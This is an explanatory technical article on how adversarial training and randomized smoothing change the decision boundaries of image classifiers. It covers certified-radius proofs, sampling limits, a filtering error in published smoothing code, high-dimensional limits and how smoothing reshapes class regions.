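# How randomized smoothing and adversarial training change the decision boundaries of classifiers

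## What are decision boundaries, smoothed classifiers and adversarial training?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one class from a fixed list (for example cat, ship or truck). Most image classifiers today are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers (the weights) that a training procedure tunes on labelled examples. The input to the network is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, so every photograph of a given size is a point in a space with one dimension per number. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so their space has 3,072 dimensions. A classifier divides this space into regions, one per class, and the surfaces where the regions meet are its decision boundaries.

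An image classifier's decision boundaries run surprisingly close to ordinary images. A change too faint for a person to notice can move a correctly classified photograph across a boundary, and an attacker can compute such a change. Two of the main remedies are adversarial training and randomized smoothing. Adversarial training trains the classifier on images altered in the worst way the attacker could manage. Randomized smoothing runs the classifier on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent answer. Both change the position and shape of the boundaries.

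### Scores, regions and boundaries

For each class i the network computes a score f_i(x), and the classifier's answer f(x) is the class with the highest score. (Networks usually turn the scores into probabilities at the end, but that step keeps their order and so moves no boundary.) The decision region of class i is the set of all inputs that receive the answer i. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary between classes i and j through the difference of two scores:

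B_ij = { x : f_i(x) − f_j(x) = 0 }

A third class may outscore both i and j on part of this set. Crossing the set there does not change the predicted class, so the decision boundary is only the part where i and j are the two highest-scoring classes. The normal direction at a point on the boundary is perpendicular to the surface. The gradient of f_i − f_j gives this direction, because the difference changes fastest along it.

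The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest decision boundary, and measuring that distance requires a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The two norms that matter most here are the Euclidean norm, written ℓ2, and the maximum norm, written ℓ∞. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single entry. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain that for images whose values run from 0 to 1, a Euclidean length of 1 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8. The usual ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which allows every entry to change by up to 8 levels. Changing every entry by the full 8 levels gives a Euclidean length of about 1.7, so distances in different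 norms need to be converted before they can be compared.

### The margin of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes the margin has an exact formula. Such a classifier returns one class where w·x + b is positive and the other where it is negative, and its boundary is the flat surface w·x + b = 0. Suppose a change δ carries x exactly onto that surface. Then w·(x + δ) + b = 0, which means w·δ = −(w·x + b). The product |w·δ| can never exceed ‖w‖ ‖δ‖, so δ must have a length of at least

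|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

and it has exactly this length when it points straight along w, the normal direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, write the shortest change out in full as δ = −(w·x + b) w / ‖w‖².

For example, if w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (2, 1), the score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5 and the length of w is 5, so the margin is 1. The shortest change that reaches the boundary is −(5/25)(3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8), which moves x to (1.4, 0.2), where the score is 4.2 + 0.8 − 5 = 0. In the maximum norm, the score is divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 7, instead of the length of w, so the margin is 5/7, or about 0.71. Lowering both coordinates by that much also reaches the boundary.

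With more than two classes, there is one such flat surface for each rival class, and the margin is the distance from x to the nearest one. The region around x is then a polyhedron, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out. The regions of a neural network have no such simple description, and no formula gives the margin.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The change must stay within a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed in a stated norm. Without this limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a ship. If the classifier labels x correctly, an adversarial example exists whenever the margin of x is smaller than ε. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces the best-known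 case, a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after the addition of a pattern no viewer would notice.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". Some of its experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable to a person, but the network still labeled 51% of them correctly. Changes of about 0.06 per pixel, computed for the network under attack, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

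*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that linear behaviour in a space of many dimensions is enough to make chosen changes much more damaging than random ones. The margin formula supports this. Suppose a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images has all 3,072 weights equal to 1 and gives some image a score of 10. The image's ℓ∞ margin is 10/3,072, or 0.0033, which is less than one brightness level. Its Euclidean margin is 10 divided by the square root of 3,072, or about 0.18. Gaussian noise spreads over all directions and mostly cancels in the sum. To flip the answer even one time in six, the noise needs a standard deviation of 0.18 on every entry, which gives it a length of about 10, some 55 times the Euclidean margin. Networks are not linear, and how well this account applies to them depends on how flat their boundaries are near real images.

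### Adversarial training

Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the score of the correct class falls behind the others. Adversarial training replaces each example with the worst one inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as a problem with two nested parts:

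minimise over the weights θ: the expected value, over training pairs (x, y), of max { L(θ, x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with an attack called projected gradient descent. For a budget in the maximum norm it goes like this:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the training image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells for each entry whether raising or lowering it increases the loss.
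3. Move every entry by one small fixed step in that direction.
4. Pull back any entry that has gone beyond the budget, and return to step 2 until the steps run out.

The training procedure then updates the weights on the resulting image with the original label. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 brightness levels within a budget of 8. To check that the loop comes near the true maximum, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence about attacks of this type, but it does not rule out an isolated point with higher loss that gradients never lead to.

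The number of gradient steps used to make the training examples affects how robust the network becomes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with a single step, which reduced the error on MNIST under the same one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, for large budgets, networks trained on one-step examples had no resistance to the multi-step attack. Their own CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Both figures have since risen considerably. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard, and the most robust CIFAR-10 model at the same budget reaches 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under a standard set of attacks. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on unaltered images, so robustness still comes with some loss of accuracy.

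All of these robustness figures are empirical. They are based on which attacks failed, and a stronger attack can always lower them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a given distance alters the answer, and randomized smoothing is the standard example. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) explains this distinction.

### The smoothed classifier, and what smoothing is not

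Randomized smoothing starts from a base classifier f, usually an ordinary network, and builds a smoothed classifier g out of its votes:

g(x) = the class c for which P( f(x + η) = c ) is largest, where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each entry

In practice a program estimates the probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies. The vote shares are g's class scores, so g has its own decision boundaries, where the two leading shares are equal. The vote shares at x can also be used to compute a certified radius, within which g's answer provably cannot change. The noise is far larger than any change the method protects against. At σ = 0.25, a noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image has a length of nearly 14, while Cohen and colleagues certify radii of between about 0.5 and 3 on much larger photographs.

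Smoothing, in the strict sense, happens at prediction time. It changes only how the program combines the network's predictions and leaves the weights unchanged. The smoothed classifier therefore has a different decision boundary from the base classifier, whose boundary stays the same.

Noise-augmented training takes place before smoothing and changes the network's weights by adding random noise to the training examples. Smoothing almost always needs this training. Cohen and colleagues explain that in many dimensions Gaussian noise practically never lands near its centre, so clean and noisy photographs occupy nearly separate parts of the space. A network trained only on clean photographs has never seen the noisy ones it must vote on, and its votes may be useless. The guarantee would still hold, but for a classifier that is often wrong. The "smoothed model" in a published experiment is therefore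 normally a network that was trained with noise and then smoothed by voting, so any comparison of its boundary with a standard network's mixes the effects of the training and the voting.

Adversarial training also changes the weights, but it uses worst-case inputs instead of inputs with random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST, allowing changes of up to 0.25 per pixel. Models trained with random noise had an error rate of 86.2% or 90.4% on attacked digits, depending on the type of noise, which is hardly better than no defence. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%. They explain the difference by the cancellation in the linear example: noise averages to zero along any one direction, including the one an attack would use, so most noisy examples are no harder than the originals. However, this attack was large, because a change of 0.25 on all 784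 pixels has a Euclidean length of 7. The result does not show that training with noise fails against much smaller changes.

### Why shape matters as well as distance

Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) note in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that how easily an attacker can fool a classifier at a given image depends on the distance to the decision boundary, not on the boundary's shape. They conclude that a defence that only blocks one particular attack, for instance by making gradients uninformative, leaves the boundary where it was, so another attack can still find the nearby errors. A defence makes the classifier more robust only if it moves the boundary farther from the image.

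The margin measures the distance to the boundary in only one direction, so boundaries with very different shapes can have the same margin. Suppose an image in 3,072 dimensions has a margin of exactly 1, and the smoothed classifier takes a vote over copies with Gaussian noise at σ = 1. If the boundary is flat, 84% of the noisy copies stay on the image's side. If the boundary is a thin needle of another class whose tip comes within distance 1, nearly all of them do. If the image's class occupies only a ball of radius 1 around it, practically none do, because a typical noise vector has a length of about 55, and the smoothed classifier returns a different class. An attacker with a budget just over 1 can fool the base classifier in all three cases, and the votes differ only because the boundaries have different shapes. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a two-class linear classifier gives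 back the same classifier, since noise added at any point on a flat boundary is equally likely to land on either side. Smoothing therefore changes a boundary only if the boundary bends or has more than one piece.

The shape of the decision boundary also affects adversarial training. The inner attack follows gradients, which works well where the boundary is nearly flat and less well where it bends a lot. The shape also determines how many separate directions lead out of the class's region within the perturbation budget, and so how much training has to correct. Two-dimensional pictures of this shape can be very misleading. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show slices around one image in which the boundary looks sharply curved, almost flat or very distant, depending on the directions of the slice.

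The effect of smoothing on the decision boundary is much better understood than that of adversarial training. Smoothing applies an explicit formula to a finished base classifier, so much of its effect can be proved. Adversarial training changes the boundary only through the weights, and García Trillos and Jacobs (2023), in *An Analytical and Geometric Perspective on Adversarial Robustness*, say that exactly how it makes a classifier more regular is hard to understand, both analytically and geometrically. The evidence also seems mixed. Mądry and colleagues argue that a robust boundary must be more complicated than an ordinary one because it has to pass between whole boxes around the training points, not just between the points, while Paiton and colleagues measured the boundaries of adversarially trained networks and found them flatter. The question is therefore how each method changes the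 boundary, and how much of that change has been proved or measured.

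## Why does voting under random noise guarantee a distance to the boundary?

When an input shifts slightly, the cloud of noisy copies around it shifts by the same amount, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. The vote shares therefore change only gradually, however jagged the base classifier's boundary is. A class with a large lead at x must still lead at every point close to x. Cohen and colleagues derived the exact distance within which this is guaranteed.

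### The theorem

Let p_A be the vote share of the leading class at x and p_B the share of the runner-up. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function, which turns a probability back into a position. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The theorem states that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer at every point whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

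R = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

The guarantee holds for any base classifier. It also holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B. This is useful in practice because nobody can compute the exact vote shares of a neural network.

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16. If the other 1% of the votes is split among several classes and the most common of them gets 0.2% of all votes, R rises to 1.30.

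### The proof

Suppose an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ. The proof finds the lowest vote share the leading class could have at x + δ, given only its vote share at x.

1. Compare the noise before and after the move. At any point z, the probability density of the noisy copies changes by the factor exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ). This factor depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies in the direction of the move. Points far ahead gain density, points behind lose it, and all points on a plane perpendicular to δ have the same factor.

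2. Find the region that loses the most. Let E be the decision region of the leading class, which has probability p_A under the noise around x. Let H be the half-space (everything on one side of a flat surface) that lies behind a plane perpendicular to δ, with the plane placed so that H also has probability p_A. Now set aside the part that E and H share. What remains of E and what remains of H have the same probability, q, around x. The remainder of E lies ahead of the plane, so its density changes by at least the factor t found on the plane itself. The remainder of H lies behind the plane, so its density changes by at most t. After the move, the remainder of E has probability at least tq and the remainder of H at most tq. So E keeps at least as much probability as H does.

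3. Compute how much H keeps. Only the component of the noise along δ decides whether a noisy copy lands in H, and that component is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The move brings the centre closer to the plane by ‖δ‖, so the probability of H falls to Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

4. Treat the rival class in the same way. A region with probability p_B gains the most if it is a half-space ahead of the input, and it then reaches Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ ).

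5. Compare the two. The leading class is certain to stay ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives ‖δ‖ < R.

The swap in the second step relies on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell from a sample which of two distributions produced it. In the numerical example, a move of length 1 is two standard deviations of the noise. At worst, it reduces the leading class to 63% of the votes and raises the rival to 37%. The guarantee ends at a length of 1.16, where both bounds reach 50%.

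The proof also shows why the noise can be so much longer than the changes it protects against. Only the noise component along the direction of the attacker's change affects the guarantee, and at σ = 0.5 the component along any single direction has a standard deviation of just 0.5.

### Why the bound is exact for a flat boundary

With a two-class linear classifier, the leading class's region is a half-space, so the proof's worst case occurs when the attacker moves straight towards the boundary. If the input is at distance m from the boundary, a noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability Φ(m/σ). Putting this into the theorem gives R = σ Φ⁻¹(Φ(m/σ)) = m, so the guaranteed distance equals the actual distance to the boundary.

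The linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 had a margin of 1 at the point (2, 1). With σ = 0.5, the leading class gets 97.7% of the votes there, and R = 0.5 × 2 = 1. With σ = 1, its share falls to 84.1%, and R = 1 × 1 = 1. More noise lowers the vote share, but each standard deviation covers more distance, and for a flat boundary the two effects cancel.

The flat case also shows that no formula using only the vote shares can guarantee a larger radius. For any move longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier that has the same vote shares at x but whose smoothed prediction changes under that move. This classifier assigns one half-space to the leading class and another to the rival, both with boundaries perpendicular to the move. Since the move can point in any direction, the largest region the vote shares alone can guarantee is the ball of radius R around x.

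### What the radius measures

R is a lower bound on the margin of the smoothed classifier, but not on that of the base classifier, because a thin region of another class can come very close to x and still receive very few votes. The guarantee therefore does not apply if a network is certified by voting but then run without it.

Even for the smoothed classifier, the true margin can be larger than R. Suppose the inputs lie on a line, the base classifier returns class A between −2 and 2 and class B everywhere else, and σ = 1. At 0, class A gets about 95% of the votes, which gives R = 1.69, but the smoothed classifier's boundary is at about 2.00. R is smaller because it is calculated for the worst case, where all of B's votes come from one side and the input moves toward that side. Here half of B's votes come from each side, so a move to the right gains B some votes on the right and loses it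 some on the left. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, make the general point that an input without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable.

### Estimating the votes

To estimate the vote shares, Cohen and colleagues' program first classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class. It then draws 100,000 fresh copies and counts the votes for that class. Reusing the first batch would bias the count, because the program chose the class for its high count in that batch. From the new count it computes a lower confidence bound on p_A, usually with the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact for proportions. It sets the rival's share p_B to 1 − p_A, as if all the other votes went to one class, which reduces the radius to σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). The program abstains if the lower bound on p_A is not above one half. The chance that it returns too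 large a radius is at most α, which Cohen and colleagues set to 0.001.

The number of samples puts a ceiling on the radius. If the true share is p, then n votes all agree with probability pⁿ. A unanimous result at 99.9% confidence therefore shows only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 votes this is 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. The limit rises very slowly with more votes:

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
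|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

These limits apply even to a base classifier that returns the same class everywhere, whose true margin is infinite. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 votes, no image can get a radius above 0.95. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers were 67% accurate on unaltered images at σ = 0.25 but only 44% accurate at σ = 1.

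When the votes are not unanimous, extra samples bring the lower bound closer to the leading class's true share but cannot raise the share itself. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, raised it by averaging the scores of 3 to 10 networks that differed only in their random training seed and using the average as the base classifier. Averaging cancels part of the error that noise causes in each network, so more noisy copies receive the leading class. The average certified radius was 5% to 21% larger than that of the best single network in the group.

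Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes far fewer votes, but the program may still abstain if the two leading classes are close. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The certificate rules out wrong answers within the radius but not abstentions, which an attacker can also cause. A change slightly shorter than the smoothed classifier's true margin leaves the leading class the same but lowers its share to just over one half, so the program will often abstain.

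### The gap between certified and measured robustness

Smoothed classifiers often withstand attacks beyond their certified distance. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap between certified and observed robustness partly to statistical estimation and partly to properties of the network that the theorem ignores.

Setting the runner-up's vote share p_B to 1 − p_A, where p_A is the top class's share, makes the certified radius smaller than necessary when the other votes are spread over many classes. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.10, this shortcut certifies nothing, while the full formula gives a radius of 0.29. But the full formula needs confidence bounds that hold for all the other classes' shares at once, and the usual method divides the permitted error α by the number of classes, which is 1,000 on ImageNet.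 Delattre and colleagues use the first small batch of votes to put the classes into groups, typically three to five, and divide α by the number of groups instead. This gives tighter bounds without extra network evaluations.

The second part concerns how steeply the network's output can change. The worst case in the proof is a base classifier that switches abruptly from one class to the other at a plane. Delattre and colleagues instead average the network's class probabilities over the noise, and these probabilities change at a limited rate. The limit is the local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change in a neighbourhood of x. If this constant is small, the abrupt switch cannot occur, so they can derive a larger radius. The gain is greatest when the leading share is low and disappears as the share approaches 1 or the noise becomes large.

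They tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.12, using a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant. The adjusted radius gave a closer estimate of the accuracy they measured under a 40-step gradient attack than the standard radius did. This supports their explanation, but the adjusted radius is not a certificate, because they estimated the local Lipschitz constant by searching for steep places near each image. The search can miss steeper places, which would make the radius too large. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a provable upper bound, but it was too large to be useful for an ordinary network. For a 110-layer network trained with noise at σ = 0.5, the product was 9.7 billion, while the search gave 19.

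The measured robustness is also uncertain. Delattre and colleagues did not attack the smoothed classifier directly, and they say this probably makes the classifier look slightly more robust than it is. Some of the gap may therefore come from a weak attack, but the experiment does not show how much.

### How discarding noisy samples breaks the guarantee

The proof tracks how the probability of a fixed region changes as the centre of the noise moves. It therefore doesn't apply if a program discards the noisy copies on which the network is unsure and computes vote shares among the rest. The new share is the probability that a copy is kept and assigned the class, divided by the probability that it is kept at all. Both probabilities change when the input moves, but the theorem covers only the first. The problem is easy to overlook because discarding copies usually increases the leading class's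 share.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives a counterexample on a line. The noise level is 1, and at position u the network gives score 0 to class 0 and (log 9)u to class 1. These scores give class 1 a probability above 0.9 exactly when u > 1, and class 0 a probability above 0.9 exactly when u < −1. The program keeps only copies where one class has a probability above 0.9, so it discards every copy from −1 to 1.

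For an input at −0.1, a noisy copy lands below −1 with probability Φ(−0.9) = 0.184 and above 1 with probability Φ(−1.1) = 0.136. Class 0 therefore gets 0.184/0.320 = 0.576 of the copies that the program keeps. With this share, the ordinary formula gives a radius of Φ⁻¹(0.576), or 0.19. By symmetry, however, the boundary of the filtered classifier is at 0, only 0.1 away. An input at 0.01 is classified as 1, even though it is 0.11 from the original input and so within the radius that the formula gives as safe.

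The correction is to count the discarded copies in the total. The formula then uses the probabilities 0.184 and 0.136 themselves:

R = (1/2) [ Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136) ] = (1/2)(−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1

This is exactly the distance to the boundary. Dividing both numbers by the same total does not change which is larger, so the filtered classifier's answers stay the same. The program needs no extra network evaluations, but it does need both numbers, because neither is above one half and the shortcut p_B = 1 − p_A would fail.

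The error can be much larger than in this example. Khilji and colleagues prove that for any share of the kept copies that the winning class might have between one half and 1, there is a filter that would put the boundary arbitrarily close to the input. The share therefore guarantees no distance unless something is known about the filter. The ordinary formula still holds, for example, if the filter keeps the copies in a fixed convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), such as the box of valid pixel values.

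They also found the error in the published code of AuditVotes, a defence with a released CIFAR-10 network. AuditVotes keeps only the noisy copies that the network classifies with a probability above 0.9, then puts the top class's share of those copies into the ordinary formula. At σ = 0.25, this gives 60.07% of test images correctly classified with a radius above 0.5. The correct count gives 32.02%, and using no filter gives 39.17%. The filter therefore lowers this network's certified accuracy, and the apparent gain comes entirely from dividing by the wrong total.

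Within some of the invalid radii, the classifier's answer does change. Khilji and colleagues searched for such changes near 128 images, selected without looking at the network's output. For 12 of them, they found a nearby point that the filtered classifier assigns to a different class, and they confirmed each change with fresh noise. These points lay at 86% to 99% of the supposedly safe distance given by the invalid formula. The search could have missed such points near other images, so more of the 128 may be affected.

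### Limits in many dimensions

The formula for R does not include the number of dimensions d, but d matters when the budget limits the change per pixel. Changing every entry by ε gives a Euclidean length of ε√d, so a radius of R guarantees safety only against changes of up to R/√d per entry. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, and the radius of 1.16 from the example covers changes of up to 5.3 brightness levels out of 255. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph, √d is about 388, and the same radius covers less than one level.

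Covering the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 levels on an ImageNet photograph would require a radius of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying that radius would require a noise level of at least 3.2, on pixels whose values run only from 0 to 1.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that a different kind of noise might suit other norms better, but three groups published results against this in 2020. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) studies noise drawn independently for each entry from any single symmetric, continuous distribution. Its proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of all the entries. The sum of d independent noise values, each with standard deviation σ, has standard deviation σ√d, and for large d it is close to Gaussian whatever the individual distribution is. An attacker who raises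 every entry by ε raises the sum by εd. The attack therefore succeeds once εd exceeds some multiple of σ√d, or equivalently, once ε exceeds the same multiple of σ/√d.

In full, for a norm ℓp with p above 2, Kumar and colleagues prove that the certified radius can be at most

σ / (2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × [ 1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B ]

For the maximum norm, the power of d is √d. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.99 and 0.01, no independent noise of this kind can certify a radius of more than about 16 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 or 2.3 on ImageNet. Gaussian noise certifies about a third as much in both cases, so other noise of this kind could improve on it by at most about a factor of three, regardless of dimension. Uniform noise in a box is worse, with a limit that shrinks like 1/d.

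In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) derive a lower bound on the noise needed to certify a given radius. The bound applies to any noise distribution that protects every possible base classifier. For a per-pixel budget ε and an image with d pixels, the standard deviation of the noise on 99% of the pixels must grow at least in proportion to ε√d. They conclude that on large enough images the noise will obscure the picture and the smoothed classifier will become trivial.

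Yang, Duan and colleagues prove the most general of these limits in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020). In the maximum norm, no scheme that uses only the vote shares can certify useful accuracy beyond a radius that shrinks like 1/√d, even if the scheme chooses different noise for different inputs.

How serious this is for photographs depends on how much noise they can tolerate. Cohen and colleagues observe that the same picture remains recognisable under stronger noise at a higher resolution. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image with a quarter of the noise, so σ can be four times as large for the 224 × 224 image as for the smaller one. Since √d is also four times as large, the per-pixel radius stays the same instead of shrinking. Extra pixels that mostly repeat their neighbours therefore do little harm, but the argument does not apply to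 inputs whose extra dimensions carry separate information.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) instead smooths in a space with fewer dimensions and proves a Euclidean radius for the original full-size image. A per-pixel guarantee derived from that radius would still be smaller by a factor of √d.

### Certified accuracy and its cost

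Certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. In 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues reported 56.08% at a radius of 0.14 for their baseline, an ordinary smoothed network with σ = 0.5 and 2,000 noisy copies per image. This network had a certificate on 70.06% of the images, so about one image in seven had a certified but wrong answer.

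On CIFAR-10, Khilji and colleagues certify 39.17% accuracy at a radius of 0.5 without a filter. The best adversarially trained network reaches 75.28% under attacks that can change an image by a length of up to 1.7. The two networks differ in much more than their defence, and neither smoothing figure is a record, but the comparison gives an idea of how much lower accuracy can be when it has to be proved.

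The other drawback is computing time. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual requirement at 10,000 to 100,000 network evaluations per image. Its alternative evaluates the network once, approximates how noise would spread the network's scores, and samples from that approximation. The paper reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. But the approximation treats the network as linear around the image. This is reasonable for small noise, but smoothing noise is large. The confidence bound covers only errors from sampling the approximate distribution, so whether the radius holds for the real network also depends on how close that distribution is to the real votes.

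Zargarbashi and colleagues save time by accepting a weaker guarantee. They replace the certificate with a test that needs one network evaluation instead of 1,950, and they calibrate it on a separate set of images. At the same radius of 0.14, 56.11% of ImageNet images pass the test. An answer that an attack has changed may also pass, in at most 5% of cases, but this limit is an average over all images and does not apply to any particular image.

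## How does smoothing change the shape of a class region?

The certificate gives a minimum distance between an input and the smoothed classifier's boundary, but it does not show where that boundary lies relative to the base classifier's. Yang and colleagues write the vote share of a class at x as the probability that noise centred on x lands in that class's region. The network's scores therefore affect the smoothed boundary only through the regions they produce, so the effect of prediction-time smoothing on simple shapes can be worked out by hand.

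### Blurring a region and cutting at one half

For a single region the operation has three steps:

1. Give every point inside the region the value 1 and every point outside it the value 0. This is the region's indicator function.
2. Blur the function by replacing the value at each point with a weighted average of the values around it, using Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ. The result is the class's vote share.
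3. Keep the points where the class has the largest share. With two classes, these are the points where the blurred value is above one half.

Smoothing leaves a half-space unchanged, and therefore any two-class linear classifier too. With two classes, every other convex region shrinks along its entire boundary at any noise level, and the surrounding region gains the space it loses. This is because, for any point on the convex region's boundary or outside it, some flat surface passes through the point and has the whole region on one side. The half-space on that side gets half of the votes. The region fills only part of that half-space, so it gets less than half, and the point goes to the other class.

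How much it loses depends on the shape.

### Slabs, spikes and corners

A slab is the region between two parallel flat surfaces. Only the noise component perpendicular to its surfaces can move a copy out of the slab, so the dimension of the space makes no difference. The sides of a slab of width 4σ barely move. A slab narrower than 1.35σ vanishes, because even for a point halfway between the surfaces, fewer than half of the noisy copies land inside.

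A spike is thin in many directions at once. Suppose a long, round region has radius r in k directions and extends without limit in the others. The noise has k components that can carry a copy out, and their combined length is about σ√k. The spike vanishes when r is less than the median of that length. At σ = 0.25 this gives:

| Directions in which the region is thin | Radius below which it vanishes |
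|---|---|
| 1 (a slab) | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 2.49 |
| 3,071 (a needle among CIFAR-10 images) | 13.85 |

The last radius is large, since every valid CIFAR-10 image lies within 27.7 of the uniform mid-grey image. Smoothing therefore removes even a needle half as wide as the whole set of possible images. This improves robustness if the needle belongs to a wrong class and points at a correctly classified image, but smoothing also removes a needle of the same shape that holds the correct class.

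Smoothing removes the tip of a wedge-shaped class region. The simplest case is a right-angled corner in the plane. At a point that is s₁ from one side and s₂ from the other, a noisy copy stays in the corner with probability Φ(s₁/σ) × Φ(s₂/σ), because the two noise components are independent. The new boundary is the curve on which this product is one half. Far from the tip, one factor is nearly 1, so the other is close to one half and the boundary barely moves. On the line that bisects the corner, both factors are 0.707, which puts the new boundary 0.55σ from each side and 0.77σ from the old tip.

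A region loses more at a corner where more surfaces meet. If ten flat surfaces meet at right angles, each factor has to be 0.933, and the new boundary lies 1.5σ from every surface and 4.7σ from the tip. A round cone in d dimensions loses about σ√(d − 1)/tan θ from its tip, where θ is the angle between its axis and its side. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the loss is about 13.9 when θ = 45° and about 2.4 even for a very blunt cone with θ = 80°.

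### A ball in many dimensions

Let a class occupy a ball of radius R, with a second class everywhere else, and take a point at distance r from the centre. If the centre is the origin, the squared distance of a noisy copy from the centre is

‖x + η‖² = r² + 2 x·η + ‖η‖²

The middle term averages zero. The last term averages dσ², and in many dimensions it varies little around that value. A typical copy therefore has a squared distance of r² + dσ², and the vote is tied when this equals R². The ball keeps its centre and shrinks to a radius of about

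√(R² − dσ²)

If dσ² is larger than R², the ball vanishes. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) gives the exact probability using the noncentral chi-squared distribution, which describes the squared length of a Gaussian vector whose mean is not zero.

With d = 3,072 and σ = 0.25, dσ² is 192. A ball of radius 20 shrinks to a radius of √208, or about 14.4. The class changes abruptly near the new boundary. At a distance of 13.4 from the centre, the ball's class gets over 99.9% of the votes, and at 15.4 it gets less than 0.1%. A ball of radius 13 disappears because its R² is 169, which is less than 192. Even at its centre, only about one noisy copy in two million lands inside the ball.

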